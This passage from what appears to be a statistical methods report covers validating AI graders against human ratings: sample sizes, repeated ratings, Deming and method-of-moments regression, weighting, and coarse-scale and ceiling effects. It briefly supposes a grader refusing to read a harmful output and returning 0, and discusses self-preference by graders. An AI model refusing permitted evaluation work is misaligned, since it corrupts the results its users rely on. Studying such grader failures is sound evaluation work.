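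If a particular decision level matters, the study also needs enough items near it, because a straight line fitted mostly to distant points may miss a local bend. *Activated clotting time in inpatient diagnostic and interventional settings*, a study of a blood-clotting test, reports that regulators wanted 50 or more measurements at each of three decision points, in addition to CLSI's 100 samples across the range. Its researchers set a minimum of 150.

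Some tests for AI graders need fewer items because they give less detailed results. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the alt-test that takes at least three human ratings per item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Passing means that the grader is about as useful as a typical rater, but it doesn't determine the grader's slope. The evalstats software, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), requires at least 15 items to report any statistics, and at least 15 human labels when it corrects for grader bias.

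### How many ratings per item

Deming regression uses the error variance ratio λ to divide the scatter between the two sets of scores, and the simplest way to estimate λ is to score each item more than once. If three people give an item 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 6 and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4. Dividing their sum by one less than the number of ratings gives a variance of 8/2 = 4. Averaging these variances over all items estimates the error variance of a single rating. With two ratings per item, this estimate equals half the average squared difference between them.

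Suppose that the raters in the running example are noisier than the single raters compared earlier, with an average within-item variance of 3. The mean of three independent ratings then has an error variance of 3/3 = 1, as before. Repeated runs of the grader on the same item vary with a variance of 0.5. If each grader score comes from one run,

λ = 1 / 0.5 = 2

Hawkins and Kraker note that a study analysing means has to divide the variance by the number of repeats. Using the undivided variance of 3 instead of 1 here would give a λ of 6. Averaging five grader runs would reduce the grader's variance to 0.1 and raise λ to 10.

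With 100 items and three raters each, the estimate of the human variance typically has an error of about 10%. Ten grader runs per item are usually affordable and reduce the error in the grader's variance estimate to about 5%. These runs should use the same settings as the evaluation. A grader set to choose its most likely answer may return the same score every time, but it can be consistent without being accurate.

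Repeated ratings of the same item do not count as additional items. Scoring 40 items three times gives 40 pairs for the regression, not 120. Mistaking repeats for independent measurements is common. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* cites a review of laboratory research in which almost half of the studies wrongly treated repeated measurements as independent.

Human ratings are the expensive part, and a fixed number of them gives a slightly more precise slope when spread over more items with fewer ratings each. With 300 ratings, the standard error of grader A's slope would be 0.057 for 300 items rated once, 0.064 for 100 items rated three times and 0.070 for 60 items rated five times. Linnet's calculations show a similar trade-off. In a worked example from NCSS's *Deming Regression*, a guide to sample-size software, measuring every sample twice with both assays reduces the 567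 samples above to 286, which leaves the total number of measurements almost unchanged.

But if no item has a second human rating, the study can't estimate the human error. A compromise is to collect second ratings for only some items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 model responses and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. Collecting two or three ratings on every item reduces precision a little but shows whether human error changes along the scale.

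CLSI sets a higher standard in *Measurement Procedure Comparison in the Clinical Lab*. The established test should ideally have less uncertainty than the new one, through averaging if necessary. In the running example, that would mean averaging seven raters per item, since six would only match the grader's error variance of 0.5. Meeting this standard is desirable but not essential with Deming regression.

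### What repeated grading misses

Reruns underestimate the grader's error if it misjudges particular items the same way each time. For example, it might always overrate harmless outputs that mention explosives. If these errors have no overall trend along the scale, they scatter the points around the line as random error does, but they don't add to the variation between reruns.

Hawkins and Kraker found a gap of this kind when they compared vitamin D assays. The points were about 2.5 times as far from the line as earlier repeat measurements had implied. They cite work showing that leaving out this variability biases the slope upwards, and suggest that their slope of 1.105 may be too high. However, other assumptions about the errors gave similar slopes.

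The same check works for graders. With a slope of 1, the vertical distances from the line should have a variance of G + H, which is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 in the running example. Suppose the variance is actually 2.5. If the raters are a random sample of the intended population, the differences among them already reflect the error in the human mean, so the extra 1.0 probably comes from item-specific disagreement, unless the relationship is curved. Adding it to the grader's error variance raises that variance from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers λ from 2 to 0.67. The number of items needed to detect a slope of 0.9 then rises from 380 to about 700.

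### Why raters should share items

Some raters are harsher than others. Suppose one rater scores everything a point too high and happens to receive the severe outputs, while another scores everything a point too low and receives the mild ones. A mild item with a true score of 3 then gets an average human score of 2, and a severe item with a true score of 7 gets an 8. Grader A is unbiased and gives them 3 and 7, but its apparent slope is 4/6, or 0.67, which makes it look like grader B.

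*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared its graders with two annotators who checked whether sources supported the claims in AI-generated answers. Each annotator had a separate set of about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator on 82% of claims and with the second on 94%. This difference is hard to interpret because the first annotator may have been more lenient or may have had more borderline claims. The annotators had both labelled the same 49 claims beforehand and agreed on 88% of them, but all 49 were in the first annotator's set, so the graders were compared with the second annotator on different claims.

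If every rater scores every item, differences in severity between raters shift all the human means equally and can't distort the slope. The analysis should then subtract each rater's average before computing the within-item variance, because a shift common to all items isn't random error. The shift still affects the intercept. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average severity of three raters is typically off by about 0.4 points, and adding items doesn't reduce that error. With thirty raters, the error would be about 0.13 points.

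In a rotating panel, each rater scores only some of the items, so a study can use more raters. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five people rated 198 answers, with three ratings per answer and about 119 answers per person. Each pair of raters shared about 60 answers on average, enough to compare their severity. Four of the five also wrote the paper, so the panel's average rating may differ from that of the intended users. Contreras recruited 151 people, who gave about six ratings each. With random assignment, severity differences in such a large pool behave like random error, and the within-item variance should include them.

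### Separating tuning items from validation items

Developers usually improve a grader by comparing its scores with human scores, rewriting the prompt and trying again. The items they use for this can't also validate the grader. In the running example with 40 items, the standard error of the slope is about 0.1, so a prompt with a true slope of 0.85 can easily have an estimated slope of 0.95. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one closest to the identity line is selecting partly for luck, which won't carry over to new items.

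Machine-learning researchers routinely set aside test data for this reason, but Arawjo finds that systems for building automated graders rarely separate the data used to align a grader from those used to validate it. Laboratories follow a similar rule under CLSI's *EP09-A3*: measurements that staff make while learning to use a new instrument can serve as evidence that they are qualified, but not as study data.

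The simplest safeguard is to set the validation items aside before anyone writes the prompt. Scored examples inside the prompt belong with the tuning items, since the grader has seen their answers. So do any items used to choose between several graders. If the outputs include near-copies, such as several responses to the same request, all of them should go to the same side of the split. (Related items also affect how the bootstrap should resample.)

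### Items without a single correct score

The design so far treats disagreement among raters as error around a true score. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that many items have more than one reasonable rating. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a single rater may accept both readings. Most studies still make raters choose one answer.

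That choice loses information. Suppose half the raters call each of two comments toxic. For the first comment, half are sure it is toxic and half are sure it isn't. For the second, everyone finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. The averages are identical, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would find far more support for removing the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced choices which answers raters found reasonable unless the instructions specify how to choose when more than one is.

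They tested the consequences with eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks. Each model scored every item ten times, both with a single answer (forced choice) and with every answer it considered reasonable. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most closely with humans under forced choice, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the comparison allowed for all reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

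The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. The 30% figure depends on the assumptions in that simulation, but the differences between models came from the models' own answers. On a task about fluent writing, models that chose the negative answer also accepted the positive one with probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

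A regression on averaged ratings still has a clear meaning when no single rating is correct, because the true score is a population average. A grader on the identity line reproduces that average, but it may not resolve ambiguous items as a particular user would want. If half the raters give an output 1 and half give it 9, a grader that gives it 5 matches the average but agrees with none of the raters.

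Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters before data collection how to resolve ambiguous cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. With a harm rubric, raters could be told to score the most harmful reasonable reading. Where that isn't possible, the researchers suggest collecting all reasonable answers for a small subset of items. In their experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. On a 0–10 scale, raters could give the lowest and highest scores they would accept for those items, which would help distinguish grader errors from reasonable readings hidden by the average.

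## Fitting the line when both scores contain error

Most people would fit the grader's scores against the human scores by ordinary least squares, the default in most software, but the resulting line is too flat because the human scores contain error. The method minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, so it treats the human scores as exact and attributes every deviation to the grader. As a result, even an unbiased grader seems to compress the scale.

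### Attenuation

The ordinary slope is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the human scores. In the running example, the human scores have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the true scores and 1 from error. Grader A's scores have a variance of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The covariance is 4, because the two errors are unrelated and only the true scores contribute to it. The fitted line for grader A therefore has

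slope = 4 / 5 = 0.80

intercept = 5 − 0.80 × 5 = 1.0

although its real slope is 1 and its real intercept is 0. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. Error in the grader's scores doesn't cause it, since that changes neither the covariance nor the human variance. Error in the human scores spreads them out without adding any covariance. It makes up a fifth of their variance here, so the slope is a fifth too low. Grader B's slope falls in the same proportion, from 0.70 to 0.56.

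The ordinary line estimates the grader's average score among items with a given human score. For items that a human scored 9, grader A's average is 8.2, and the line gives the same value (1.0 + 0.80 × 9 = 8.2). The line correctly predicts the grader's score from one noisy human score, but it doesn't describe how the grader's score relates to the true score.

In a review of how biologists fit lines, Warton et al. (2006) illustrate the difference with Francis Galton's data on the heights of parents and their children. The points scatter around the identity line, yet ordinary regression predicts that children will be only about two thirds as far from the average height as their parents. Warton et al. recommend ordinary regression for prediction, even when the horizontal variable contains error, but advise against using it to test whether a slope equals 1.

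Collecting more items makes a false rejection more likely, because the slope stays at 0.80 while its standard error shrinks. With 100 items, a joint test of intercept and slope on the ordinary regression line would reject grader A about 95% of the time at the 5% level. The test would also usually reject an unbiased second human, whose slope would be 0.80 too.

Work on AI graders often assumes that the human label is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, treats automated grading as a measurement-error problem in which only the grader's label contains error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) drops that assumption for right-or-wrong labels. When a human annotator makes mistakes, error rates measured against the annotator's labels describe how often the grader disagrees with the annotator, not how often it is wrong. If the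 annotator's own error rates are known, we can use them to correct the grader's measured rates, provided that the annotator and the grader make their mistakes independently. Deming regression makes a similar correction for numerical scores.

### Deriving the Deming line

Let V be the variance of the true scores, H and G the error variances of the human and grader scores, and b the slope. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, then

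human variance = V + H

grader variance = b²V + G

covariance = bV

The data supply the three quantities on the left. There are four unknowns on the right, so many different slopes fit equally well, and something has to come from outside. Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, traces the usual solution to the 1870s. Robert Adcock assumed that the two error variances were equal. A year later Charles Kummell assumed only that their ratio was known, and argued that experienced practitioners know enough about their measurements to agree on a value. The method takes its name from W. Edwards Deming, who included it in a later book. (Higher moments such as skewness can supply extra equations, but they are hard to estimate without many items.)

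Write s_h for the human variance, s_g for the grader variance and c for the covariance. The third equation gives V = c/b. Substituting this into the other two gives H = s_h − c/b and G = s_g − bc. Since H = λG,

s_h − c/b = λ(s_g − bc)

This is a quadratic equation in b. When the covariance is positive, its positive solution is the Deming slope:

b = [λs_g − s_h + √((λs_g − s_h)² + 4λc²)] / (2λc)

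The intercept is the average grader score minus b times the average human score. For grader A, with λ = 2,

b = [9 − 5 + √(4² + 4 × 2 × 4²)] / (2 × 2 × 4) = (4 + 12) / 16 = 1

and the intercept is 5 − 1 × 5 = 0. Grader B's scores have a variance of 0.7² × 4 + 0.5 = 2.46 and a covariance with the human scores of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so

b = [4.92 − 5 + √(0.08² + 4 × 2 × 2.8²)] / (2 × 2 × 2.8) = (−0.08 + 7.92) / 11.2 = 0.70

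and the intercept is 5 − 0.70 × 5 = 1.5. Both lines are now right.

The same formula also comes from a least-squares argument, which NCSS uses in its software manual. Each item has an estimated position on the line, and the fit minimises the sum over all items of

(human score − estimated true score)² + λ × (grader score − estimated grader score)²

With λ = 2, a deviation in the grader's score counts twice as much as an equal deviation in the human score, because the grader's scores are more precise. Suppose a human gave an item 9 and grader A gave it 8. The fit places the item at 8.33, which moves the human score by two thirds of a point and the grader's score by one third. Ordinary regression would leave the human score at 9. With λ = 1, deviations in the two scores count equally, and the method minimises perpendicular distances to the line, which is known as orthogonal regression.

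### How much the choice of λ matters

The table gives the slope that a very large study would produce for each value of λ. The last column is for an unbiased assay with the same error variances as grader A but much more variable true values (variance 100).

| λ used in the fit | Grader A | Grader B | Assay-like data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary regression) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 (ratio upside down) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.995 |
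| 1 (common software default) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.998 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| 6 (human variance not divided by three raters) | 1.07 | 0.79 | 1.003 |
| Infinity (no grader error) | 1.125 | 0.88 | 1.005 |

The choice of λ matters little in laboratory comparisons because the samples often span a tenfold range or more. The errors are then small next to the differences between samples, and even the most extreme choices of λ move the slope by only 1%. When Hawkins and Kraker fitted the vitamin D comparison described earlier with λ set to 1 and then to 25, the slope rose only from 1.086 to 1.096.

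For a grader on a 0–10 scale, the same range of choices of λ moves the slope from 0.80 to 1.125. Leaving λ at 1 makes grader A look slightly compressed. The resulting error of 0.06 in the slope is as large as the standard error in a study of 100 items, and adding items doesn't reduce it. Ordinary sampling error in λ matters much less. If the estimate of λ from repeated ratings is off by 10%, grader A's slope changes by less than 0.01. Errors in λ become damaging when they reach a factor of two or more.

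One such mistake, inverting the ratio, is easy to make because sources disagree about which variance goes on top. This report, like NCSS, divides the error variance of the horizontal variable, here the human scores, by that of the vertical variable. Gillard and Minitab's *Example of Orthogonal Regression* divide the other way, so the correct entry in Minitab for the running example is 0.5. Entering 2 there gives a slope of 0.88 for grader A. *Errors-in-Variables Regression*, Caldwell's guide to the R package SimplyAgree, uses both versions on one page. It defines λ with the horizontal variable on top, but its formula for estimating λ from the two methods' percentage errors has the vertical variable on top. A simple check for any program is to enter a ratio very close to 0, which should reproduce the ordinary regression line if the program uses the same convention as this report.

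When λ is unknown, the slopes fitted at its two extreme values still give a range that contains the true slope, apart from sampling error, as long as the two errors are unrelated. For grader B that range is 0.56 to 0.88, so a large study could show that the grader compresses the scale even without an estimate of λ. For grader A the range includes 1, so we can't tell from the data alone whether it is biased.

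Some grader studies compare the spread of the two sets of scores, which implicitly assumes a particular λ. Gillard calls the corresponding method geometric mean regression. Its slope is the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by that of the human scores, and it is correct only if the error variances of the two sets have the same ratio as the variances of their true values. For grader A, this slope is 0.95.

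### Item-specific disagreement

The previous section estimated the grader's error variance by running it several times on each item, but for a language model this estimate is nearly always too low. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides a grader's error on an answer into its average over many runs and the fluctuation around that average, and notes that averaging more runs shrinks only the fluctuation. Part of the average error may be constant or proportional bias, which the fitted line captures. The rest is item-specific disagreement, which the estimate misses because it repeats on every run.

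How much a grader's scores vary between runs depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. *LLM Judges as Raters* ran its graders at a temperature of 0.7, and much of the variation between runs came from that setting. Lowering the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but not the mistakes the grader repeats in every run. The estimated λ therefore rises even though the grader is no more accurate.

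A grader can be perfectly repeatable and still often be wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Perplexity's Decider, a model that picks a score from a rubric's permitted options without writing any text. It gave identical answers to every question they repeated, but in its main configuration it matched the rounded average human rating on only 41% to 70% of judgments, depending on the dataset. Human error or overall bias caused some of those misses, but estimating the Decider's error variance from reruns would give zero, making λ infinite.

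Greater consistency also does not indicate greater accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores correlated less well with the human scores than Qwen's did.

Using a different model for each repeat would not solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors that Jev, another model of the Decider's type, made on seven sets of rating-scale data. On these items, language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Many of the items had divided the human raters, so some of the labels may be debatable. Even so, differences between models would understate the error they share.

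Human ratings don't have this problem if each item's ratings come from different people, because the within-item variance then includes the raters' habitual reactions to particular items. If one person rated the same item twice, the variance would leave out that person's habitual reactions, just as rerunning the grader leaves out the grader's.

Suppose that graders A and B each have item-specific disagreement with a variance of 1, in addition to the variance of 0.5 found by rerunning them. Their scores then have variances of 5.5 and 3.46, while their covariances with the human scores stay the same. As before, the correct λ falls to 0.67.

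| λ used in the fit | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 (from reruns) | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| Infinity (from identical reruns) | 1.375 | 1.24 |

Setting λ too high always raises the estimated slope. This makes grader A, which is unbiased, seem to exaggerate differences between items. The error is more dangerous for grader B because λ = 2 hides most of its compression, so a study of moderate size could easily find no significant difference between its slope and 1.

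Carroll and Ruppert (1996), in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, argue that people who use orthogonal regression usually estimate only the ratio of the measurement errors. They leave out equation error, which is the distance between an item's true values and the line. This omission typically makes the slope too steep, because the method overcorrects for attenuation.

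Warton et al. illustrate equation error with a plot of brain mass against body mass in 62 mammal species. Humans lie far above the line because they have large brains for their size, and weighing more brains more carefully wouldn't bring them closer to it. Repeated measurements can reveal measurement error, but not equation error. A grader that always overrates harmless outputs mentioning explosives departs from the line in the same way.

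An example in NCSS's manual shows how much this can matter. It has ten pairs of measurements, with stated error variances of 0.032 on the horizontal axis and 0.008 on the vertical, which gives λ = 4 and a Deming slope of 1.001. But the points scatter around the line with a variance of about 0.70, roughly 17 times what the stated errors would produce. If the horizontal error variance is 0.032 as stated, nearly all of the remaining scatter is equation error in the vertical direction, and the slope should be about 0.87.

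### A slope that needs only the human error

That figure of 0.87 comes from a formula that leaves out the grader's error variance altogether:

slope = covariance / (human variance − human error variance)

The denominator of the slope should be the variance of the true scores, which is the human variance minus the error variance. The corrected slope is 4 / (5 − 1) = 1 for grader A and 2.8 / (5 − 1) = 0.70 for grader B. Item-specific disagreement doesn't affect either slope, because it adds only to the grader's variance, which the formula doesn't use. Warton et al. call this approach method-of-moments regression. The intercept follows from the two averages, as before.

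If each human score is the mean of several ratings, the formula needs the error variance of that mean, not of a single rating.

We can also use the fitted slope to estimate the grader's total error variance, which is the variance of the grader's scores minus the slope times the covariance. For grader A with the added disagreement, this is 5.5 − 1 × 4 = 1.5. Reruns account for 0.5 of it, so the item-specific part is 1.0. If we recalculate λ using the total of 1.5 and refit the Deming line, we get exactly the same slope, because both methods then solve the same three equations.

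The method-of-moments slope doesn't use the grader's error variance, so it is somewhat less precise. If grader A had no item-specific disagreement, this slope would need about 30% more items than a Deming slope with the correct λ to reach the same standard error. That loss of precision is modest, and accepting it avoids an assumption that is probably false.

A narrow spread of true scores is a bigger problem. Warton et al. warn that the slope becomes erratic when measurement error makes up much of the variance. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the human error variance of 1 is overestimated by 10%, grader A's slope is 4 / (5 − 1.1) = 1.03. With a true variance of 1, the same mistake gives 1 / (2 − 1.1) = 1.11. In an extreme case, the estimated error variance could exceed the total human variance, making the denominator negative and the result meaningless. Spreading the items along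 the scale and averaging more raters both help. Warton et al. also found that the standard formulas for this slope's uncertainty don't always work well in small samples, and they suggest resampling the data instead.

Like Deming regression, the method still depends on the human and grader errors being unrelated. If the raters see the grader's score before giving their own, for example, they may copy some of its mistakes. This raises the covariance and makes the slope too steep.

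For a language-model grader, the method-of-moments line is usually the safer main result, but a Deming line with λ estimated from reruns is a useful comparison. If the two slopes are close, item-specific disagreement probably has little effect on the conclusion. If the Deming slope is clearly higher, the most likely reason is disagreement that doesn't show up in the reruns.

### When the error varies along the scale

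So far the error variances have been the same at every score. In many assays the error grows with the concentration, and a plain Deming fit then gives too much influence to the noisy samples at the top. In 1990 Kristian Linnet published a weighted version for errors that are proportional to the true value. In NCSS's implementation, each item gets the weight

w = 1 / [(x + λy) / (1 + λ)]²

where x and y are the two measurements. The program fits an unweighted line first, uses it to estimate the true values, recalculates the weights from those estimates and fits again, until the line stops changing.

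Weighting can reverse the conclusion about which kind of bias is present. Caldwell compares two batches of a test for ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The unweighted line has an intercept of 5.2 (95% interval 0.9 to 9.5) and a slope of 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01), which suggests a constant bias and no clear proportional one. The weighted line has an intercept of −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) and a slope of 1.031 (1.018 to 1.043), which suggests a proportional bias and no clear constant one. The interval for the weighted slope is also a quarter as wide. Caldwell prefers the weighted fit because plots of the unweighted one show serious problems.

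Hawkins and Kraker criticise Linnet's method for assuming that the error falls to zero as the concentration does. Real instruments rarely achieve this, so the method relies too heavily on the lowest samples. They also object that it gives both measurements of a sample the same basic weight, which is right only if the true line is close to identity. They simulated 10,000 studies of 120 samples with a true intercept of 2, a true slope of 1.5 and errors of 20%. Linnet's slopes were typically off by 0.24, compared with 0.09 for a fit that weighted each measurement correctly. When the true line was the identity line, Linnet's slopes were slightly more accurate, typically off by 0.050 compared with 0.054. Linnet's method is therefore least reliable when the two measurement methods disagree, which is when the size of the bias matters most.

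Their replacement uses a precision profile, which is a function that gives the error variance at each true value. Their standard choice is

error variance = σ² + (κ × true value)²

This is nearly constant at low values and nearly proportional at high ones. Without outside information about the profile, the program estimates σ and κ together with the line, although the user still has to supply λ. In simulations, the estimates of σ and κ were badly biased, but this hardly affected the line. The fitted line depends only on the shape of the profile, because multiplying every error variance by the same number leaves the line unchanged.

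Hawkins and Kraker then simulated comparisons based on three real vitamin D assays, again with 10,000 studies for each pairing and 100 samples per study. They measured each method's efficiency relative to a fit that used the true error variances. A method with 50% efficiency needs roughly twice as many samples to do as well as that fit. For the slope, the new method's efficiency ranged from 91% to 100%. The range was 69% to 89% for Passing-Bablok regression, which uses the median of the slopes between pairs of points, and 47% to 93% for Linnet's method with λ = 1.

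The new method did worst when one assay was much more precise than the other and the fit wrongly used λ = 1. Its efficiency at the medical decision level of 12 ng/mL then fell to 75%, while Linnet's method with a suitable λ reached 91%. Getting the shape of the profile slightly wrong made almost no difference. All of these simulations had average correlations above 0.96, which grader studies rarely approach.

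Neither weighting scheme suits a typical rubric. On a 0–10 scale, Linnet's weights would count an item that the grader and the human raters both scored 1 as much as 81 items that both scored 9, and an item that both scored 0 would have an infinite weight. Relabelling a 1–5 scale as 0–4 would change the fitted line, although the grader would be the same. Hawkins and Kraker's standard profile avoids the infinite weights, but its error variance can only stay level or rise with the score. Rubric errors are more likely to be largest in the middle of the scale, where raters can score too high or too low, and smaller near the ends.

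Hawkins and Kraker's program for known profiles accepts any function, so an analyst could estimate the human and grader variances at different scores and supply curves that peak in the middle. Estimating these variances takes many repeated ratings, and the grader's curve would also have to include item-specific disagreement.

The unweighted fits are a reasonable starting point for graders, because unequal error variance doesn't bias them in large samples. The method-of-moments slope needs only the average human error variance over the items in the study, while Deming regression needs the ratio of the average error variances of the human and automated scores. Both fits are somewhat less precise than a well-weighted fit, and their standard errors have to come from a method that allows for unequal variance.

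## Coarse scales, ceilings and outliers

Deming regression and the method-of-moments line both depend on squared distances, so a single outlier can change the slope considerably. Such an outlier might occur when a grader refuses to read a harmful output and returns 0. Laboratories often limit the effect of outliers with Passing-Bablok regression, which uses medians instead of squared distances. It suits instruments that report many digits, but it fails on whole-number rubric scores.

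### How Passing-Bablok regression works

The method builds the line from the slopes between pairs of items:

1. For every pair of items, divide the difference in grader scores by the difference in human scores. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs.
2. Drop pairs in which the two items have the same human score and the same grader score, because no single line joins them. Drop slopes of exactly −1 too. Pairs that differ only in the grader score count as infinitely steep.
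3. Sort the N remaining slopes and count how many are below −1. Call this number K.
4. Find the median, then move K places up the list. The result is the slope in position (N + 1)/2 + K, or the average of positions N/2 + K and N/2 + K + 1 if N is even.
5. Subtract slope × human score from each grader score. The median of these differences is the intercept.

The shift in step 4 has the same effect as moving the K steepest downward slopes to the top of the list. A steep downward line and a steep upward line are both nearly vertical, and a small error in a human score can turn one into the other. Without the shift, such errors would lower the median.

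Suppose five items have human scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and grader scores of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The slopes between the ten pairs of items range from 0.5 to 1, and the Passing-Bablok line has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 1.25. If the grader refuses to read the last output and gives it 0 instead of 8, four of the pairwise slopes become negative, two of them below −1. The Passing-Bablok slope falls only to 0.71, whereas a Deming slope with λ = 1 falls from 0.75 to −0.11. In a larger study where 10% of items are outliers, 81% of the pairs contain no outlier, so the median slope changes little.

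This resistance comes with assumptions. The relationship has to be straight, the two sets of errors need distributions of the same shape, and the ratio of their typical sizes has to match the slope. When the slope is 1, the last condition means λ = 1. The method has no setting for any other value. If true scores and errors follow bell curves, a very large study gives

slope = (covariance + grader variance) / (covariance + human variance)

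which is 8.5/9 = 0.94 for grader A and 0.67 for grader B. Passing-Bablok regression would therefore make unbiased grader A look slightly compressed even if its scores had unlimited decimal places.

### Why whole-number scores defeat it

On a 1–5 scale, two scores can only differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, so only eleven positive, finite slopes are possible: 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1, 4/3, 3/2, 2, 3 and 4. The estimate has to be one of these slopes or the midpoint of two neighbours. The most common slope is usually 1, because any two items on which the grader and the human agree exactly will produce it.

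Suppose 100 items include 20 at each human score from 1 to 5, and the human scores are exact, so ordinary least squares gives the right line. The grader matches the human on every 2, 3 and 4, but scores some of the 1s as 2 and an equal number of the 5s as 4.

| Items moved inward at each end (out of 20) | Least-squares intercept and slope | Passing-Bablok intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0 and 1 |
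| 14 | 0.84 and 0.72 | 0 and 1 |
| 15 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.20 and 0.60 | 1.25 and 0.58 |

With 14 items moved at each end, the grader misses most of the extreme outputs, but Passing-Bablok regression still returns exactly the identity line. The method's original formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1 for the slope, so a laboratory would report no proportional bias. Moving one more item at each end drops the slope from 1 to 0.75.

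Pioda (2021), in *New ideas for method comparison*, found that rounding biased Passing-Bablok regression even on much finer scales. Pioda simulated pairs of instruments that round their results, with true values from 3 to 8, and ran 400 studies of 100 samples each at every true slope. A sound procedure should accept agreement most often when the slope is 1. When both instruments reported two significant digits, Passing-Bablok regression accepted agreement most often at slopes above 1, with all four ways of calculating the confidence interval that Pioda tried. The bias was weaker but still visible with three digits on both instruments, and almost disappeared with four. Deming regression did not show this bias.

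Pioda suspects that ties make the shifted median go wrong, and concludes that laboratories should abandon the method. That recommendation rests on a single set of simulations, and a laboratory whose instruments report four digits has less reason to follow it. The case for abandoning the method is stronger for rubrics, because a 1–5 rubric allows only five different scores, while two significant digits between 3 and 8 allow 51 different results.

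Newer versions of the method don't solve this problem. Passing and Bablok later published an equivariant version, in which changing the units of one set of scores changes the slope to match. It takes the median of the slopes' absolute values. In 2022 Jakob Raymaekers and Florian Dufey published an algorithm that computes it fast enough for very large datasets. None of the slopes in the example above is negative, so the equivariant version gives the same results there as the original. With continuous scores it estimates the ratio of the two spreads, which equals the true slope only for a particular value of λ.

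Averaging makes a coarse scale a little finer. The mean of three human ratings on a 1–5 scale can take 13 values instead of five, but averaging repeated runs of an automated grader doesn't help if it returns the same whole number every time.

Deming and method-of-moments fits are less affected, because they average over all the items and rounding mostly adds a little scatter. Rounding by the human raters doesn't change the target, since the true score is the average of the scores people actually give.

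### Reducing the weight of stray points

Pioda's replacement is M-Deming regression. It first fits an ordinary Deming line and measures each item's distance from it. Items within a cut-off distance keep their full weight. Beyond the cut-off, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the distance, so an item at four times the cut-off distance gets a quarter of the full weight. The program refits the line with the new weights and repeats until the line stops changing. The user still has to supply λ.

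The protection reduces power somewhat when there are no stray points. In Pioda's simulations with 100 samples over a wide range, ordinary Deming regression had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.024, while M-Deming regression needed a slope of 1.026 for the same chance. M-Deming would need nearly a fifth more samples to match ordinary Deming's power. A stricter variant, MM-Deming, can reduce a point's weight to zero and loses more power.

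Resistant fits can also hide what a safety evaluation is meant to find. In the row of the table with 14 items moved at each end, 72 items lie on the identity line and the other 28 lie one point away from it. A resistant method may treat those 28 as outliers, although they are the only evidence of bias. Someone should read the outliers before any program reduces their weight. If a refusal or a formatting error caused a score of 0, the grader needs to be repaired, but a serious misjudgment of a severe output belongs in the results.

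### What floors and ceilings do to a line

A rater who thinks an output deserves 10 out of 10 can only err downwards. Average scores near either end of the scale therefore shift towards the middle, and they shift more when the rater is noisier.

The effect can make an unbiased grader look biased. In the running example with three raters per item, a single human rating has an error variance of 3 and a grader A score has an error variance of 0.5. If raters and grader both record anything above 10 as 10, their averages are:

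| Underlying severity | Average human score | Average grader A score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

The true score is the human average, so grader A seems to overrate the most severe outputs by 0.4 points. The line becomes too steep near the top only because the grader is more consistent than the human raters. A grader less consistent than the raters would show the opposite pattern.

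Ceilings also create false signs of favouritism. If a grader is one point too lenient with everyone on a 1–5 scale, outputs from its own model family that deserve about 3 receive 4, but outputs from another family that deserve 4.5 can't receive more than 5. The grader adds a full point for its own family and at most half a point for the other, which looks like self-preference.

This problem also arises in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes in two groups. Yamauchi (2020) argues in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* that such comparisons shouldn't assume linearity when the outcome is a rating, because the difference between two ratings isn't well defined. Lee and Lee (2025) call the method problematic for outcomes with limits in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*.

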